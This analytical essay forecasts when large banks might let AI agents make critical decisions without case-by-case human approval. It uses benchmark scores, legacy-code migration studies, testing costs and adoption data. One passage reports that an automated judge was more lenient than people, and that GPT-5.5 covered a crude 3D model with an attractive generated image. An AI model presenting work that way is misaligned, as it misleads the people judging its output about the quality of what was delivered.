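*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, including floor plans, animations, data analysis and web applications. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as a paid professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%.

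By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, the best score jumped to 41.3% with Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

As AI improves, it becomes worth buying for more firms and more tasks, so improvement should speed up adoption and raise its ceiling. But adoption has not kept pace with improvement. The odds that the best agent would match the professional rose about 27-fold in thirteen months, while the odds that an EU firm used AI rose by about 60% during 2025. The two numbers measure different things, but a gap that wide suggests that something other than model quality is holding firms back.

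Rapid improvement in AI can delay a purchase. An insurer planning a £2 million integration project has a reason to wait if next year's agent will need half the work, though this doesn't apply to a monthly subscription. Cloud services also improved while firms were adopting them, but no measure of their quality rose this fast.

For critical operations, the index is only loosely relevant. A bank needs an agent that is almost never wrong about one narrow kind of decision, and a 41% pass rate on varied commissions is little evidence of whether an agent meets that standard. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents didn't fail more often on projects that had taken professionals longer, so a bank can't assume that a decision is safe to hand over just because a clerk makes it in two minutes.

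### Rewriting old systems

Cloud providers couldn't do much about the old programs their customers wanted to move. AI agents can now read and rewrite those programs.

In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on software that a Brazilian company sells for managing shopping malls. The software is written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. They had Claude Code rewrite 12 features in a modern language, each in a single pass with no human corrections. Alves, who maintains the old system, had listed 331 business rules and database operations in the original code and checked how many the new code reproduced.

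| Complexity | Features | Share of old behaviour reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 92% |
| Medium | 4 | 81% |
| High | 2 | 47% |

The average feature took about five minutes. A simple one cost $1.66 and a complex one $10.28, which is very little compared with an engineer's salary. But the two complex features, which calculate water and energy charges and route purchase requests for approval, contained half of the code, so a firm that had finished the ten easier features would have converted only the other half.

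The 47% probably understates what a firm could achieve now. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which several newer models have overtaken, and a real team would test the result and ask for corrections. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped the company's own engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations".

Investors took the prospect seriously earlier in the year. On 23 February Anthropic described how Claude Code could analyse programs written in COBOL, a language from around 1960 that many banks still depend on. IBM, which sells the mainframes that run much of this code, lost 13.2% of its market value that day, its worst fall since October 2000. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics* cites an estimate that 95% of American cash-machine transactions run on COBOL.

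IBM answered the same day. *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026) argues that translating the code is the small part of the job. The hard parts are redesigning how the data is stored, replacing the system that runs the program, and keeping transactions correct under a heavy load. Thomas runs IBM's software business, so he has an interest in making this argument, but TSB's failed weekend migration supports him, because the trouble there was the new platform. His objection is weaker for the roughly 40% of COBOL that, by his own figure, runs outside mainframes.

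How much time faster engineering saves depends on how much of a migration is engineering:

total time = waiting time + engineering time ÷ speed-up

Suppose a seven-year migration is half engineering and half waiting for contracts, security checks and approvals. If AI makes the engineering four times as fast, the migration takes 3.5 + 3.5 ÷ 4, or about 4.4 years. Even if the engineering took no time, the migration would still take 3.5 years. TechTarget's *As AI gets faster, the enterprise bottleneck moves* (2026) describes the same effect inside companies, where speeding up one step shifts the delay to data, identity checks, workflows or testing.

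### Decisions with nothing to compare them with

A bank that moves its ledger can run the old and new versions side by side and check that they agree. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check at American Express. The team used an ordinary program, not a language model, to translate COBOL into Java, then ran both versions on the same inputs and compared the results.

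To help test more of the code, the AI agent proposed the same small change to both the COBOL and Java versions when no input could reach part of the program. The system kept a change only if it let the tests reach new code and the two versions still agreed. On an internal program similar to those in live use, the tests covered 91.9% of the branches (the possible outcomes of each decision in the code). The Java matched the COBOL in every accepted test. It had to reproduce the COBOL's mistakes too, since other systems may depend on them.

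When an AI agent decides whether to release a suspicious payment, the bank has no old program to check the decision against. It has its clerks' past decisions, but clerks disagree and make mistakes, so somebody has to judge whether each of the agent's decisions was reasonable.

Using another AI system as the judge doesn't yet solve this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until it agreed with people about older models. On two newer models, the judge was more lenient than people were. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. An evaluator could see the problem only by opening the 3D file.

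Testing an agent can take a lot of human judging. If the agent makes no serious error in n cases, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is under 1 in 10,000, the bank needs 30,000 cases with no serious error. At ten minutes each, judging them takes 5,000 hours, or about three people for a year. When the supplier replaces the model, the bank has to repeat at least part of the test, so an improvement that speeds up adoption elsewhere adds delay here.

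Defenders of AI can fairly reply that no clerk ever passed such a test. If clerks make a serious error in 1 case in 200, an agent needs only 600 clean cases to show that it does better. Many decisions also have results that show whether they were right. Customers usually report a fraudulent card payment within weeks, and a bank can let the agent make practice decisions alongside its clerks without risking money. The delay will therefore be short for frequent decisions with quick results and long for rare ones. A bank that makes 500 large corporate loans a year would need 60 years to collect 30,000 cases, so it would have to settle for a weaker test.

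### Jobs and accountability

When a bank moved its ledger to the cloud, its clerks mostly kept using the same screens. But giving a decision to an AI agent changes or removes the clerk's job. The bank may need fewer people to decide cases and more to set limits, check samples and handle appeals. Ferenczi and colleagues expect software engineers to shift similarly, from writing code to setting goals and the tests that a result must pass. Banks can misjudge this change, as Commonwealth Bank of Australia did with its voice bot.

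The bank also has to decide who is responsible when the agent makes a bad decision. British banks must name senior managers who are personally accountable to regulators for parts of the business, and those managers will want to know how the agent works before they let it make decisions without their approval.

Both problems should slow AI down, but probably not by much, because banks have solved them before. Conventional software already blocks card payments and scores loan applications without a person approving each one, and regulators hold the bank responsible for the results. Explaining a language model's decisions will be harder, because its reasons are less clear than those behind a score built from a dozen known factors.

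### The firms still to adopt

If AI spreads mainly among firms that already have cloud services and good data, adoption will slow once those firms have adopted it. The remaining firms will tend to be small. In the 2018 survey, the share using or testing AI was about 5% among the smallest firms and 62.5% among those with at least 10,000 employees.

In Eurostat's 2025 figures, 20% of EU firms use AI and 52.7% pay for cloud services. If firms without paid cloud services never adopted AI, its share could still rise to 52.7%, but reaching half of all firms would require 95% of the cloud buyers to adopt it. The shortage of ready firms would therefore be hardly visible today and become severe near the halfway point.

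That is a worst case. Cloud adoption is still growing, and an employee can use a free chatbot at a firm that doesn't pay for any cloud service. Growth in Denmark also showed no sign of slowing as AI use passed half of firms. This difference is a reason for caution about forecasts of near-universal adoption, but it barely matters for large banks, which have plenty of cloud contracts.

### Whether organisations set the pace

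In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' abilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They therefore ask how to make trials faster.

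Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that safety-critical uses lag decades behind the invention of the methods. In the newer essay, they add that AI has improved quickly on tasks where anyone can check the answer, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their own trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading agents. A payment decision that a customer will dispute within a month is much easier to check than a loan to a new kind of business.

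Others think this underrates how unusual AI is. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that the earlier essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

The best case against an organisational limit begins with the work that makes up much of it, such as connecting systems, writing tests, documenting controls and training staff. Capable agents can do a growing share of this work. An agent that operates a computer through the same screens as a clerk may need no new connection to the old system. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on a version of OSWorld, a test of computer use. The rest of the limit consists of choices, which competition can change. A new bank built around agents has no old systems to integrate and no clerks to retrain. If it can offer loans at much lower cost, older banks will have to copy it or lose customers.

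The disagreement is therefore partly about whether firms lack labour or permission. Agents can supply labour, such as preparing a supervisor's paperwork in an afternoon, but they can't make the supervisor trust it, and a loan still takes years to go bad. New banks need a licence, so supervisors control that route too. For critical decisions, Kapoor and colleagues are probably right for the next several years. Their case is weaker over a longer period, because each bank that runs an agent without trouble adds evidence that makes the next approval easier.

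### A worked forecast for large banks

The following forecast is an illustration of the method, and several of its inputs are judgements that nobody has measured.

The event occurs when at least 50 of the 100 largest banks in the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU let an AI agent make one class of critical decisions, such as releasing or blocking suspicious payments, without a person approving each case. Staff may check samples afterwards. The agent must be built on a language model, which excludes conventional fraud scoring and trading programs.

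The forecast starts from cloud's lag, but no published figure gives the year when half of large banks first ran critical operations in the cloud. The closest available evidence is the 2018 survey, in which Zolas and colleagues found that by 2017 about 78% of firms with IT functions bought some cloud service, but only about a quarter reported buying it for all of those functions. Going from a quarter to half requires the log-odds to rise by 1.1, which takes about seven years at cloud's European pace of 0.15 a year and about two at its early American pace of 0.54. That puts the halfway point between 2019 and 2024, or 13 to 18 years after Amazon began renting out servers in 2006.

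Fifteen years is a reasonable middle value, close to the 14 years between Amazon's cloud launch and Capital One's closure of its last data centre. The survey is an imperfect anchor because most of its firms are small and few are banks. It also measures broad use of the cloud, while the event requires only one class of decisions, so fifteen years may be too long.

Cloud's fifteen-year lag consists of eight years before a typical large firm starts migrating and seven years for the migration itself. Splitting those seven years evenly between engineering and waiting is a compromise between Netflix's experience and the Pentagon's. Applying the fifteen-year lag to AI without adjustment gives a forecast of 2040, counting from the start of 2025, when general-purpose agents were coming onto the market.

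| Part of the delay | Cloud (years) | AI, best guess | AI, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a typical bank starts | 8 | 2 | 2–4 |
| Engineering | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3.5 |
| Contracts, security checks and supervisors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2–5 |
| Judging the agent's decisions | 0 | 2 | 0.5–5 |
| Changing jobs and accountability | 0 | 1 | 0–2 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 5–19.5 |
| Date of the event | 2040 | 2035 | 2030 to mid-2044 |

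The cut from eight years to two is the largest adjustment and the best supported, because most of the British firms surveyed have already deployed agents. The upper value of four years allows for banks whose agents only advise and that haven't begun to plan anything more.

Engineering time falls from cloud's 3.5 years to 1.5 because AI can do part of the work and the bank needs to connect only one class of decisions. It could fall to six months if agents work through existing screens, or stay at 3.5 years if old code proves as hard to convert as the shopping-mall software's complex features. The wait for contracts and supervisors stays as long as it was for cloud, since nothing in the evidence shows that supervisors approve AI faster. It could be shorter because banks already have contracts with the large suppliers, or longer because supervisors have less experience with agents.

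The two years for judging decisions cover a trial alongside the clerks, at least one year-end, and some retesting after the model changes. Six months might be enough for card payments. Loans might need five years, about as long as the Swedish breast-screening trial took. The last adjustment adds a year for new jobs and lines of responsibility, though banks' long experience with automated scoring could reduce that to zero.

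The two ends of the range are the cases where every part goes quickly and where every part goes slowly. These cases are less extreme than they sound, because the parts are connected. Very capable agents would shorten both the engineering and the judging, while one serious accident at a large bank would lengthen nearly everything. The table also omits the possibility that supervisors will always require a person to approve such decisions, to which a careful forecaster would give some probability.

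### What moves the date most

When each AI estimate is varied on its own, the time a bank spends judging its agent's decisions moves the date most. Six months of judging puts the event in mid-2033 and five years puts it in 2038, a difference of four and a half years. Engineering time and the wait for approval each move the date by three years. If AI cut engineering to six months, the event would come only one year earlier, in 2034. The forecast therefore depends less on progress in rewriting old code, which gets most of the attention, than on how quickly a bank can find out whether its agent was right.

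A separate calculation, starting from the 2% of firms in the Bank of England's survey that had broadly autonomous agents, gives a date close to 2035. If the log-odds of that share rise by 0.52 a year, the pace of AI adoption in Europe since 2023, the share reaches half in about 2034. Denmark's pace of 0.69 gives about 2032, and cloud's 0.15 gives about 2052. The survey includes insurers and smaller firms, and some of those agents may not make critical decisions, so the agreement with 2035 is partly luck.

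The wording of the forecast event can matter more than any of these inputs. In the same survey, 22% of firms had agents that act alone but need approval for certain actions. If those firms count, the share reaches half by about 2029 at the European pace, five years earlier than under the stricter wording.
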